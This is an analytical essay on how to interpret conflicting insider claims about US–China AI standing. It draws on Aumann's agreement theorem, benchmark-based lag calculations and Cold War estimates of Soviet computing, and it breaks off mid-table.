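# Why well-placed insiders disagree about who leads in AI, and how a forecaster should weigh what they say

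## What insiders disagree about, and the four possible reasons

National AI standing means how a country compares with others in artificial intelligence, on a stated measure at a stated date. Much of what the public hears about it comes from insiders: people whose posts give them access to evidence the public lacks, such as classified reports or unreleased models. Presidents, intelligence chiefs and the heads of AI companies are all insiders in this sense. On the question of how far China trails the United States, they contradict one another:

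- Donald Trump, the US president, in January 2026: "We're leading China by a lot."
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in September 2025: China is "nanoseconds" behind.
- The US Commerce Department, in May 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, is about eight months behind the best American ones.

Tuquero's (2026) fact-check, *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, includes the remarks by Trump and Huang, and Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* gives the Commerce Department's figure. "A lot" could describe a lead of eight months but "nanoseconds" could not, so at least one of these verdicts needs interpreting before a forecaster can use it.

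A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A lag, such as the Commerce Department's eight months, is the time the follower takes to reach a level of performance after the leader does. Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models. Export controls are rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making machines to other countries. In January 2026, for example, US rules barred Nvidia from selling China its strongest chip, but the government had just allowed it to sell the next strongest, with a tariff and a cap on volume. A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint written judgment of the US intelligence agencies, in which an agency may record its dissent. A person's prior is what they believed before seeing the evidence, and their posterior is what they believe afterwards.

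### Why the disagreement is a puzzle

Disagreement between two insiders is more surprising than disagreement between a newspaper reader and an intelligence chief. Each insider has good evidence, knows that the other does too, and can hear what the other concludes. If an official with secret reports thinks that China is a year behind, that opinion is itself evidence, and another insider who only wants the truth should take it into account.

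The mathematician Robert Aumann formalized this intuition in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because both people must know the fact, each must know that the other knows it, each must know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

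A blog post, *Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, retells Aumann's own illustration. Two people look at a coin that may be bent. They share a prior that the coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, so both give 1/2 to heads on the next toss. Each then sees one toss that the other doesn't. The one who saw heads moves to 2/3 and the one who saw tails to 1/3. (Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, here means adding one to the number of heads and dividing by the number of tosses plus two.) Then they tell each other only their numbers. Since each knows the other saw a single toss, 1/3 must mean tails and 2/3 must mean heads. Both now know of one head in two tosses, so they agree on 2/4, or 1/2.

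*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) gives a short general proof. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's probability is 70 percent and Ben's is 40. Take the smallest set of possible situations that is commonly known to contain the truth. Ann would have different evidence in different parts of this set, but her probability must be 70 percent in every part, or it would not be common knowledge. Someone who started from the prior that Ann and Ben share, and knew only that the truth lay in this set, would average Ann's probabilities across the parts and get 70 percent. The same reasoning about Ben gives that person a probability of 40 percent. One person cannot hold both probabilities, so Ann's and Ben's cannot differ if they are common knowledge.

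Two insiders can know each other's probabilities and still disagree if those probabilities are not common knowledge. Suppose there are four equally likely cases, and a rival country will catch up within a year only in cases 1 and 4. An intelligence analyst can tell whether the truth is one of cases 1 and 2 or one of cases 3 and 4. An executive can tell only whether it is case 4. If the truth is case 1, the analyst knows that it is 1 or 2 and puts the probability of catching up at 1/2, while the executive knows only that it is not 4 and says 1/3. Each can work out the other's number without asking. But the executive cannot rule out case 3, in which the analyst would think case 4 possible and so would not know whether the executive's number was 1/3 or 1. The executive therefore cannot be sure that the analyst knows the executive's number, so the numbers are not common knowledge.

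The two reach agreement by telling each other their estimates. When the executive says "1/3", both can rule out case 4. The analyst had already done so and repeats "1/2". In case 3 the analyst would now have said "0", so the executive can rule out case 3 too and moves to 1/2. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that exchanges like this end in agreement, though the two may repeat the same conflicting numbers for many rounds first. The figure they settle on can differ from the one they would have reached by pooling all their evidence, but this is rare.

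Insiders probably don't disagree just because they know too much to share. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that when two people have a common prior, the number of messages they need to exchange depends on how closely and how reliably they want to agree, but not on how much they know. After they exchange about a thousand bits, there is less than a 10 percent chance that their probability estimates still differ by more than ten percentage points.

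In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) reviewed the theorem under more realistic assumptions and found that most of it survives. Ann and Ben need not be certain that they heard each other correctly. They can also be biased, as long as some part of each mind treats its own first impressions as data and corrects for the bias. But the theorem still requires them to have a common prior.

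### Four ways real insiders can differ

Insiders keep disagreeing in public, so at least one of the conditions must not hold for them. They may be answering different questions, they may have seen different evidence, they may have started from different priors, or they may not be reporting what they believe.

Aumann's two people give probabilities for the same event, but Trump was talking about AI as a whole and the Commerce Department about a single model. Journalists also measure the gap in different units. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent of performance, the lowest on record, while *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. One insider may even say that each country leads in something. In January 2026 David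 Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar, said the US had better models and chips and China had an advantage in power generation. A forecaster can test whether insiders are making different comparisons by settling what is being compared before weighing anyone's word, which resolves some of the contradictions.

Most people explain the disagreement by different evidence, but Aumann's result leaves less room for that explanation than common sense does. The two coin-watchers saw different tosses and still agreed, because each could work out the other's toss from the other's estimate. Secret evidence can sustain a disagreement only while insiders have not exchanged estimates in this way, and mostly they have not. An insider who says that one side leads "by a lot" has not given a probability, so listeners cannot work out the evidence behind the claim. The head of an AI company sees that company's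 unreleased models but has to guess at the rival's. An intelligence chief may have good reports on the rival but know the laboratories at home only from visits. A forecaster can account for this by finding out what each insider could see, and up to what date.

But people who share their evidence differ too. In the "missile gap" quarrel of the late 1950s, US agencies drew several estimates of Soviet long-range missile strength from much the same intelligence. Priors can do this, including priors about the source. *Aumann’s Agreement Revisited* has an example from E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability. Mr A and Mr C both think that a certain drug is 90 percent likely to be safe. A Mr N then goes on television and calls it unsafe. Both men are sure that Mr N would say so if the drug really were unsafe. They part over what he would do if it were safe: Mr A gives a false alarm a 1 percent chance,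 Mr C gives it 99 percent. For Mr A the probability that the drug is safe becomes

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.08,

and for Mr C, with 0.99 in place of 0.01, it stays at about 0.90. They began with the same opinion of the drug, heard the same broadcast, made no error, and ended 80 points apart. A forecaster gets at priors by asking how far one event should move the estimate. An insider whose verdict swings on a single model release, or does not budge after several, has probably given away a good deal about where he or she started.

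Researchers dispute whether reasonable people can have different priors at all. Aaronson argues that if a career or a set of friends made two people differ, we should look at what they believed before it, because everything afterwards was only more evidence. Cowen and Hanson trace this back to conception and observe that DNA can't hold detailed opinions on every topic people argue about. It could plausibly hold one general belief, that one reasons better than other people. That belief, combined with the accidents of how each person first encountered a subject, would produce endless disagreement. In one survey they cite, 94 percent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

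Cowen and Hanson therefore call typical disagreements dishonest, by which they mean that people condemn self-favoring beliefs in others but rely on such beliefs themselves, usually without noticing. They doubt that lying explains much everyday disagreement, since most people feel that they believe what they say.

Testimony about national AI standing is not everyday conversation, though, and the speaker may simply not be candid. Nvidia's sales to China depend on export controls, which a verdict like Huang's may help to loosen or tighten. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026, during a summit with China, that the two countries could set up a protocol on AI safety only because the US held the lead. His statement was both a judgment about technology and a move in a negotiation. In such cases a forecaster can ask what the speaker gains from the verdict. The answer is useful whether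 the speaker is shading the truth or sincerely believes something convenient, and a forecaster rarely needs to know which.

Cowen and Hanson also give a way to tell when a disagreement doesn't come from differences in evidence. If Ann and Ben are honest and share a prior, then once Ann has given her number, she cannot predict whether Ben's next one will be higher or lower. Real people often can. So if a forecaster can predict, before a particular insider speaks, that the verdict will be lower than everyone else's, private information is probably not what sets that insider apart. The forecaster can look for such a pattern in past verdicts, and compare them with what happened to see how much the pattern has reduced accuracy.

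### Do real people reason this way?

Aaronson concedes that hardly any argument in history has looked like the exchange between the analyst and the executive. People often see the same evidence and draw opposite conclusions, and *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) finds that their disagreement can persist even when it is common knowledge.

The philosopher Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, argues that Aumann's theorem is limited in scope as well as unrealistic. Scientists who have read one another's work for decades still disagree about theories, and jurors who have sincerely debated a verdict still disagree about guilt, yet neither group looks irrational. Aumann's proof also needs more assumptions than his one-sentence statement of the theorem mentions. For instance, it must be common knowledge what the shared prior is and that each person revises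 by Bayes' rule. Lederman constructs cases in which two people share a prior and revise correctly but lack this common knowledge about each other, and so can agree to disagree.

A little mutual doubt can have a large effect. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* gives another example, in which two people each learn the result of a coin toss from a private source that is right 99 percent of the time. Each thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is unreasonable on this subject and would have announced the opposite result regardless of the evidence. If one hears heads and the other tails, and they tell each other, each raises the estimated chance of being wrong from 1 percent to about 4.6 percent, and the estimated chance that the other is unreasonable from 20 percent to about 93 percent. An intelligence chief and a company head could likewise leave a meeting still confident in their own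 views and much more doubtful of each other.

A forecaster needs Aumann's theorem only as a checklist of possible reasons why officials disagree, and these objections matter little for that use. The checklist can be useful even if Aumann's conditions don't describe how officials think. Lederman's cases do show that the list of four reasons is not strictly complete. Two insiders might agree on the question, the evidence and the prior, report candidly, and still differ because each is unsure how the other reasons. In practice, a forecaster can treat that doubt as one more prior, about an insider instead of the technology.

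The order of the tests matters more. A forecaster has to establish what a figure measures before judging whether the insider lacked the evidence for it or slanted it.

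## Settle what is being compared

In June 2025 David Sacks told a conference in Washington that China was "not years and years behind us in AI" but perhaps three to six months behind, Alper reported for Reuters. According to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*, the White House later explained that Sacks had meant AI models, and that Chinese AI chips were still one to two years behind American ones. The administration thus gave separate lags for models and chips, and a listener who heard only Sacks's remark could have applied it to either.

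Few speakers get a correction like that. The table below gives the main public verdicts of 2025 and 2026 and what each one compares, as far as the speaker specified it. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Arthur Mensch runs the French AI company Mistral, Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Zhang Yaqin is the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Three verdicts come from testers and analysts: CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation; the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*; and the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer of a closed, or proprietary, model keeps the parameters and sells access.

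| Speaker | Date | Verdict on China | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | June 2025 | 3–6 months behind | AI models |
| White House | June 2025 | 1–2 years behind | AI chips |
| Huang | September 2025 | "nanoseconds" behind | Chipmaking |
| Trump | January 2026 | behind "by a lot" | "AI", undefined |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | 6 months behind | AI models |
| Mensch | January 2026 | the lag is a "fairy tale" | AI in general, undefined |
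| Sheehan | January 2026 | 6–18 months | Time a Chinese company will need to match the best new US model |
| CAISI | May 2026 | about 8 months behind | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests in five fields |
| Zhang | October 2026 | 2–3 months behind | Large AI models |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months behind | The best open-weight model, on cybersecurity tests |
| Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days behind | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on a general index |

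Huang was arguing that China could make its own AI chips, so his "nanoseconds" doesn't conflict with Hassabis's six months, which is about models. It does conflict with the White House's estimate of one to two years, even after claims are sorted by subject. Trump and Mensch named no measure, so nobody can show that either was wrong. Estimates for models range from two months to eight, with Sheehan's extending further, and most of that spread comes from which model, tests and date the speaker had in mind.

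### Measures other than model quality

Trump's "by a lot" claim is easiest to defend on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But that ratio can't be converted into a lead in months, because a company with less compute can still release a model that is nearly as capable.

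Chips are harder to compare than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Chinese hardware is closing the gap in specifications, but that the software developers need to use it is bug-prone and poorly documented. Epoch AI therefore expects Chinese companies to keep preferring Western chips whenever they can get them. Comparing calculations per second will make China look closer to the West than comparing what engineers can do with the chips.

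Adoption means how much people use a country's models, and here China can look like the leader. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in the thirty days to early October 2026, more than any other model. China Daily also reports that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with 55 trillion. But a bank that buys directly from OpenAI doesn't show up in those totals, and the experts Tuquero consulted thought the available adoption figures were generally unreliable.

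Counts of patents and papers strongly favor China. The Next Web (2026) reports that China accounts for 69.7 percent of the world's AI patent filings and 23.2 percent of publications. These counts are weak evidence of who has the best model today. Epoch AI finds that the US has developed every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

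Some talent figures measure where researchers work, and others measure how many are moving. In 2022, 57 percent of the most elite AI researchers worked in the United States. The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the US has dropped 89 percent since 2017. A country can have most of the researchers and still be attracting far fewer new ones, so two officials who quote different figures can both be right while seeming to disagree.

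The right measure depends on the date of the forecast. The quality of existing models matters most for a question about next spring, but compute, chips and researchers deserve more weight for one about 2030, because they help determine which models will exist by then.

### How to calculate a lag

The simplest calculation has four steps:

1. Pick a scale on which someone has scored many models, and list each model's score and release date.
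2. Find the follower's best score.
3. Find the leader's earliest model that scored at least as high.
4. Count the days between the two releases.

Epoch AI publishes the data for this in an index that combines many tests into one number. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.60. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored slightly lower, at 150.00, as did GPT-5.1, from November 13, at 149.71. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on November 18 and scored 153.45. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days after that, so it was five months behind.

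The result is less certain than it looks. If Kimi had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have tied with GPT-5, and its lag would have been 256 days. If it had scored 3.7 points higher, it would have tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its lag would have been 74 days. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi's score, 148.4 to 159.3, includes both possibilities. The leader's score rises in jumps, so a small error in the follower's score can change the measured lag by months. This kind of data isn't precise enough to justify quoting a lag to the nearest month without a range.

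The answer also depends on the date to which the lag is measured. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro had the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, an American model that had reached it on September 1, 2026. Moonshot made the parameters downloadable on November 4, which gives a lag of 64 days. By December 3 no stronger open-weight model had appeared, and Raschka put the lag at 93 days. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on October 23, which gives a lag of 52 days. Each figure is correct for its end date. A follower's lag grows by a day each day between releases and then drops, so a verdict from the week after a Chinese release will nearly always sound better for China than one from the week before.

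Many insiders speak of points instead of months. To convert, divide the gap by the speed at which the leader has been improving:

lag in months ≈ gap in points / points the leader gains per month

Willison reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale, it scored 55 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. If the leading score rises by one point a month, Kimi is three months behind, because the leading score was 55 three months earlier. If it rises by half a point a month, Kimi is six months behind. So if the gap stays at 3 points while the leading score rises faster, the lag in months shrinks.

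Raschka's data contain a change of pace of this size. On the index Raschka used, the best proprietary model on December 3 scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leader therefore took about 84 days to climb the 14 points from Ergo's level to Kimi's, and 93 days to climb the next 31. Its pace had doubled, so a 3-point gap equaled about 18 days at the earlier pace and about 9 at the later one.

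The lag of open-weight models is also different from China's lag. An American company makes Ergo, and some strong Chinese models are closed. In March 2026 the top Chinese model on one popular leaderboard was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, ahead of every open-weight model. People often treat the two lags as the same because the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best closed one is American.

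Even with the scale, the models and the dates fixed, "how far behind?" can mean two things. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML test, distinguishes the age of the closed model that today's best open model equals from the time open models will take to equal today's best closed one. Only the first can be known so far. For each test, the team measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

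Hassabis's six months is a backward-looking figure, and Sheehan's 6 to 18 months is a forward-looking one. The two figures would match if the lag never changed. If the lag is growing, or if Sheehan thinks it could, the forward-looking figure should be longer, and Hassabis and Sheehan may agree about what has already happened.

### What the 2.7 percent gap measures

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says the US–China performance gap "has effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. That figure is based on Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, which is 2.7 percent of 1,464.

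Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players means anything. The standard formula turns a difference of d points into the probability that the higher-rated model wins:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 39 this gives 0.556, so users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100, leaving ties aside. By the same formula, the top American model's 5-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025 corresponds to a win rate of 50.7 percent. The best closed model's 174-point lead over the best open-weight model in May 2023 corresponds to a win rate of 73 percent.

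The percentage, by contrast, depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 to every Arena rating would not change how often each model wins, but it would make the gap 39 out of 2,464, or 1.6 percent. Subtracting 1,000 instead would make it 8.4 percent. For the same reason, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10. Percentages make sense for quantities such as chips or dollars, where zero means none, but an Arena rating of zero would not mean that a model had no ability.

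People compare percentages that measure different things. The Next Web sets the 2.7 percent beside a 2023 gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points and concludes that the gap has collapsed. The older figures are differences in the share of test questions that models got right, so part of the collapse is a change of unit, though the gap shrank on Arena too. China Daily calls a gap of 3 percent "the lowest on record". That figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, whose analysts put the gap at 15 percent early in 2026 and 9 percent in May. Stanford HAI put it at 2.7 percent in March, between those dates, so the two series cannot be measuring the same thing, and 3 percent is a record low only in Bloomberg's series.

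A win rate of 56 percent is a real but narrow measurement. Voters reward the answer they like, and many everyday requests are probably too easy to show a difference between two strong models. Stanford HAI also cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that companies can raise their Arena results without making a model more capable in general, for instance by trying out several variants of it. A forecaster can use Arena to predict what users will like, but it is a poor guide to which country's models can do a week of engineering work.

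### How the choice of tests moved the Commerce result

The Commerce Department's eight months is the most careful of the official figures, and it shows how much depends on the tests. In April 2026 CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, as researchers call standardized tests for AI, in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It then combined the results with a method that exam boards use. Each model i has an ability θ_i, each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the probability that the model solves the task is

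p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)).

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures, then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

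DeepSeek V4 Pro's level of 800 is roughly that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so the lag is eight months. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 199 points and GPT-5.5, released one day before it, by 460. The lag is the same whichever of the two it is compared with, because it depends only on when an American model first reached 800.

On six of the nine tests, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by an average of four percentage points. It scored 96 percent to DeepSeek's 90 on a set of graduate-level science questions, and the two tied at 96 on one mathematics contest. On the other three tests, GPT-5.5 led by an average of 35 points. It solved 71 percent of a set of hard hacking challenges, and DeepSeek solved 32 percent. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, the scores were 78 and 44. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, they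 were 79 and 46.

CAISI weighted all fields equally, and all tests within a field equally. Abstract reasoning and hacking each have one of the nine tests, while mathematics has three. So ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning test, counts for as much as the three mathematics contests combined, and the three tests with wide margins carry half the weight of these nine tests. The method also assumes that each model has one general ability. If a model is close to the frontier in mathematics but far from it in hacking, its single score depends as much on the weights as on the model.

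DeepSeek chose the tests on which it reported results. From those results, CAISI calculated that the model would be level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old, but DeepSeek itself put it three to six months behind. CAISI fixed its own list of tests before seeing any results, and two of them, PortBench and a version of ARC-AGI-2, are not public. That matters because questions from public tests end up in the text companies use to train their models, so a model can do well because it was trained on the questions.

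Independent testers did not all accept the Commerce figure. In The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the reporter suggests that CAISI has a political agenda and contrasts its finding of a widening gap with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the same index and finds DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was released only 2.2 months earlier. Since both replies rely on one index, they count as one objection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, but only on hacking. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, match closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

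| Who measured DeepSeek V4 Pro | On what | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's scores | Tests DeepSeek selected | about 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek | Its own assessment | 3–6 months |
| AISI | Hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Its own tests in five fields | about 8 months |

The WeirdML team's analysis of 17 benchmarks helps explain the spread. They found open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, and they suspect that developers of open models train toward the public tests. They also list biases that make open models look worse than they are. For example, to keep private questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose setups can degrade a model without the testers noticing. CAISI guarded against this by running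 DeepSeek's model on rented chips with the developer's recommended settings and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

SPAR (2026), a research program in AI safety, compared 194 pairs of company-reported and independent scores. Companies' scores for their own models ran five percentage points higher than the independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. SPAR also found that the measured gap between the two countries varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

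Most people want to know how well a model handles work it has not seen before. For that question, CAISI's estimate of eight months is a better starting point than two months, because its tests were harder to prepare for, it fixed the list of tests in advance, and the private-test result is consistent with its estimate. But a forecaster has to predict the number that will settle the question. If a question about DeepSeek V4 Pro resolves on a public leaderboard, the right starting point is two or three months, even for a forecaster who distrusts the leaderboard.

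Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, drew the same kind of disagreement as DeepSeek when two groups tested it within days of each other. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) placed it second in the world on a private set of office tasks, such as making spreadsheets and presentations, with a rating of 1,543 against the leader's 1,574. The British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which it scored 32.2 percent overall and the top US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Both sets of tasks were demanding, so here the kind of work mattered more than whether the test was public. An official worried about cyberattacks and an executive selling office software could each have described Kimi K3 accurately that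 week, even if their accounts seemed to contradict each other.

Either verdict would also have gone out of date quickly. ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in general intelligence in July and ninth by mid-September. The model had not changed, but American companies had released better ones.

### India's tier

Disputes about how countries other than the US and China rank in AI are often about labels that aren't tied to any measure. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, put India in a second tier of AI countries. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, objected that India belonged in the first, and cited Stanford rankings that placed it third for AI preparedness and second for talent. He also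 argued that economic returns come from spreading modest models widely, not from building the largest ones.

India's place in the second tier looks generous on frontier models. Stanford HAI charts the Arena ratings of eight companies, all of them American, Chinese or French. On skilled people and readiness to use AI, Vaishnaw had a case for placing India higher. Because "tier" doesn't specify a measure, each side can pick one on which it is right. Even a rank doesn't show the size of the gaps, since third place can be just behind second or very far behind it.

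### Rewriting a vague claim

Before weighing any insider's verdict, a forecaster can put it through these questions:

- Is it about models, chips, compute, use, research or people?
- Which models stand for each country: all of them, only those on public release, or only open-weight ones?
- Who chose the tests, who ran them, and could the developers have seen the questions?
- Is the unit months, a win rate or a share of tasks solved? If it is a percentage, what does zero mean on that scale?
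- On what date does the comparison hold, and does a model count from its announcement, its first sale or the release of its parameters?
- Does the speaker mean how long ago the leader was at this level, or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's level now?

"China is a few months behind in AI" could be made measurable as "On June 1, 2027, the best publicly available Chinese model will have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that a publicly available American model first reached between three and six months earlier." Trump's "by a lot" could become the same sentence with "at least nine months earlier", or a claim that American companies will have at least five times as much compute as Chinese companies on that date. A forecaster might reasonably think the nine-month lead unlikely and the compute lead likely. If the speaker's words don't show which was meant, the forecaster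 should estimate the probability of each and not count the remark as evidence for either.

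## Soviet computing: how the verdict changed with the measure

For three decades American officials compared Soviet computing with their own country's, and their verdicts ranged from a dangerous Soviet lead to a 15-year Soviet lag. Most of them had real evidence, but some judged the Soviet state's plans, and others the quality of its research, the date of its first machine of a given type, the number of machines it had or the performance of its weapons. Because the contest is over, a forecaster can check which of these measures gave an accurate picture.

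### The cybernetics scare

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed cybernetics in 1948 as a science of control and communication in animals and machines. The Soviet version was much broader and included what Americans were starting to call artificial intelligence. The historian Slava Gerovitch tells its story in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). In the early 1950s the Soviet press attacked cybernetics as a pseudo-science. After Stalin's death scientists rehabilitated it, and in 1961 the Communist Party's new program named it among the sciences that would help build communism. Supporters of cybernetics wanted to manage the whole planned economy through a national network of computer centers.

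John J. Ford, who headed a CIA task force on Soviet cybernetics, took these plans seriously. On October 15, 1962, he briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the house of Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. News of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted the talk, and two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an assistant to President Kennedy. Ford wrote that the communist countries had a joint program to win the East–West conflict through cybernetics and that the United States had no program. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA took no official position on the subject.

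On October 20, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger passed the warning on to Robert Kennedy. He wrote that by 1970 the USSR might have whole industries controlled by self-teaching computers, and that if America went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished."

Ford was largely right about the plans. He had read the Party program correctly, and Soviet scientists were campaigning for the network. But he was measuring commitment, and he mistook the scientists' commitment for the government's. Soviet officials doubted that the reform would work, and many stood to lose power if computers took over economic decisions. They reviewed, revised and reorganized the project until it stopped.

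In November 1962 the president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' efforts, and Wiesner set up a panel of leading scientists. One of them, the economist Kenneth Arrow, had already judged the Soviet effort by its results rather than its plans. He wrote that month that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than American corporations were collectively doing, and that nobody had worked out how to use the mass of economic data the Soviets collected. The psychologist and AI researcher Herbert Simon, who took part in the panel's work, recalled that the panel called the CIA's document "a fairy story". He added that the opposite finding would have brought American AI research all the money it could use for years, which makes the panel's verdict more credible. In 1964 Wiesner visited the Soviet Union and could find only one modern automated factory, a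 champagne bottling plant.

### Counting papers and institutes

In 1964 the CIA completed a more detailed report on artificial intelligence research in the USSR, drawing mainly on published Soviet work. Its analysts judged that Soviet progress on search (looking through possible steps toward a solution), pattern recognition and learning "compares favorably with US advances". They found Soviet work on planning and induction at a very early stage, but noted that the West had made little progress there either.

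The analysts made this judgment in a report that left out ordinary digital computing. They expected many decision procedures to run better on analog machines, possibly ones modeled on the brain. If they were right, a shortage of digital computers would matter little to Soviet AI. But researchers went on to do nearly all their AI work on digital computers, so the analysts' verdict on the quality of Soviet ideas was a poor guide to what Soviet laboratories would be able to build.

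Two years later the analysts measured progress by counting institutions. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) listed six new cybernetics institutes, which about doubled the total, along with at least four new journals, six major conferences and more than 100 new computer centers. The analysts concluded that Soviet progress was accelerating. They also praised a new computer, the BESM-6, as a considerable advance, but they were comparing it with earlier Soviet machines. When they did cite a comparison with the United States, it was less alarming. An American review of switching theory, the mathematics behind computer circuits, found the Soviets behind overall but ahead on several problems.

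Gerovitch, in Baltic Worlds, describes some of these institutions from the inside. According to a 1964 CIA report, architects were already drawing up plans for the Moscow headquarters of the automated economic system, but the institute responsible for that system had a few rooms and no computer. It received its first in 1967, a slow and unreliable Ural-14B, and installed it in a local high school. Most Soviet computer centers had a single machine, unconnected to any other, and in 1968 all of Lithuania had nine computers. An analyst who counted centers gave each of these centers the same weight as a large American installation.

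The verdict changed once analysts counted machines. *Production of Computers in the USSR* (CIA, 1971) estimated that the Soviet Union had made about 800 computers in 1970 and the United States about 16,000, a ratio of 20 to 1. For 1955 to 1969 the totals were 5,200 and 90,000, or about 17 to 1, so the American lead in yearly output was larger in 1970 than it had been on average during the years of the scare. Schlesinger had also named 1970, and the CIA now described the Soviet computer industry as troubled and lagging.

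### The estimates of the 1980s

By the 1980s nobody in Washington was warning of a Soviet lead in computers, but estimates of the lag still depended on who was measuring and what they measured. National Intelligence Estimate 11-12-83, whose summary volume appears in the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984), covered Soviet military technology as a whole. The agencies put the Soviets about five years behind the West in technology "available for application to future military systems", meaning technology ready to enter a weapons program, which would usually produce a finished weapon five to 12 years later. The five-year lag was an average over very different fields. The Soviets led the world in chemical warfare but trailed by as much as 15 years in some areas of computing.

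The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology: Little Prospect for Catching Up* (1985) covered only civilian computers. For most products, the analysts counted the years between the first delivery by an American company and the first Soviet delivery of something that did the same job. This was often easy, because many Soviet machines were copies of American ones.

| Product | Soviet lag in years, CIA, March 1985 |
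|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 |
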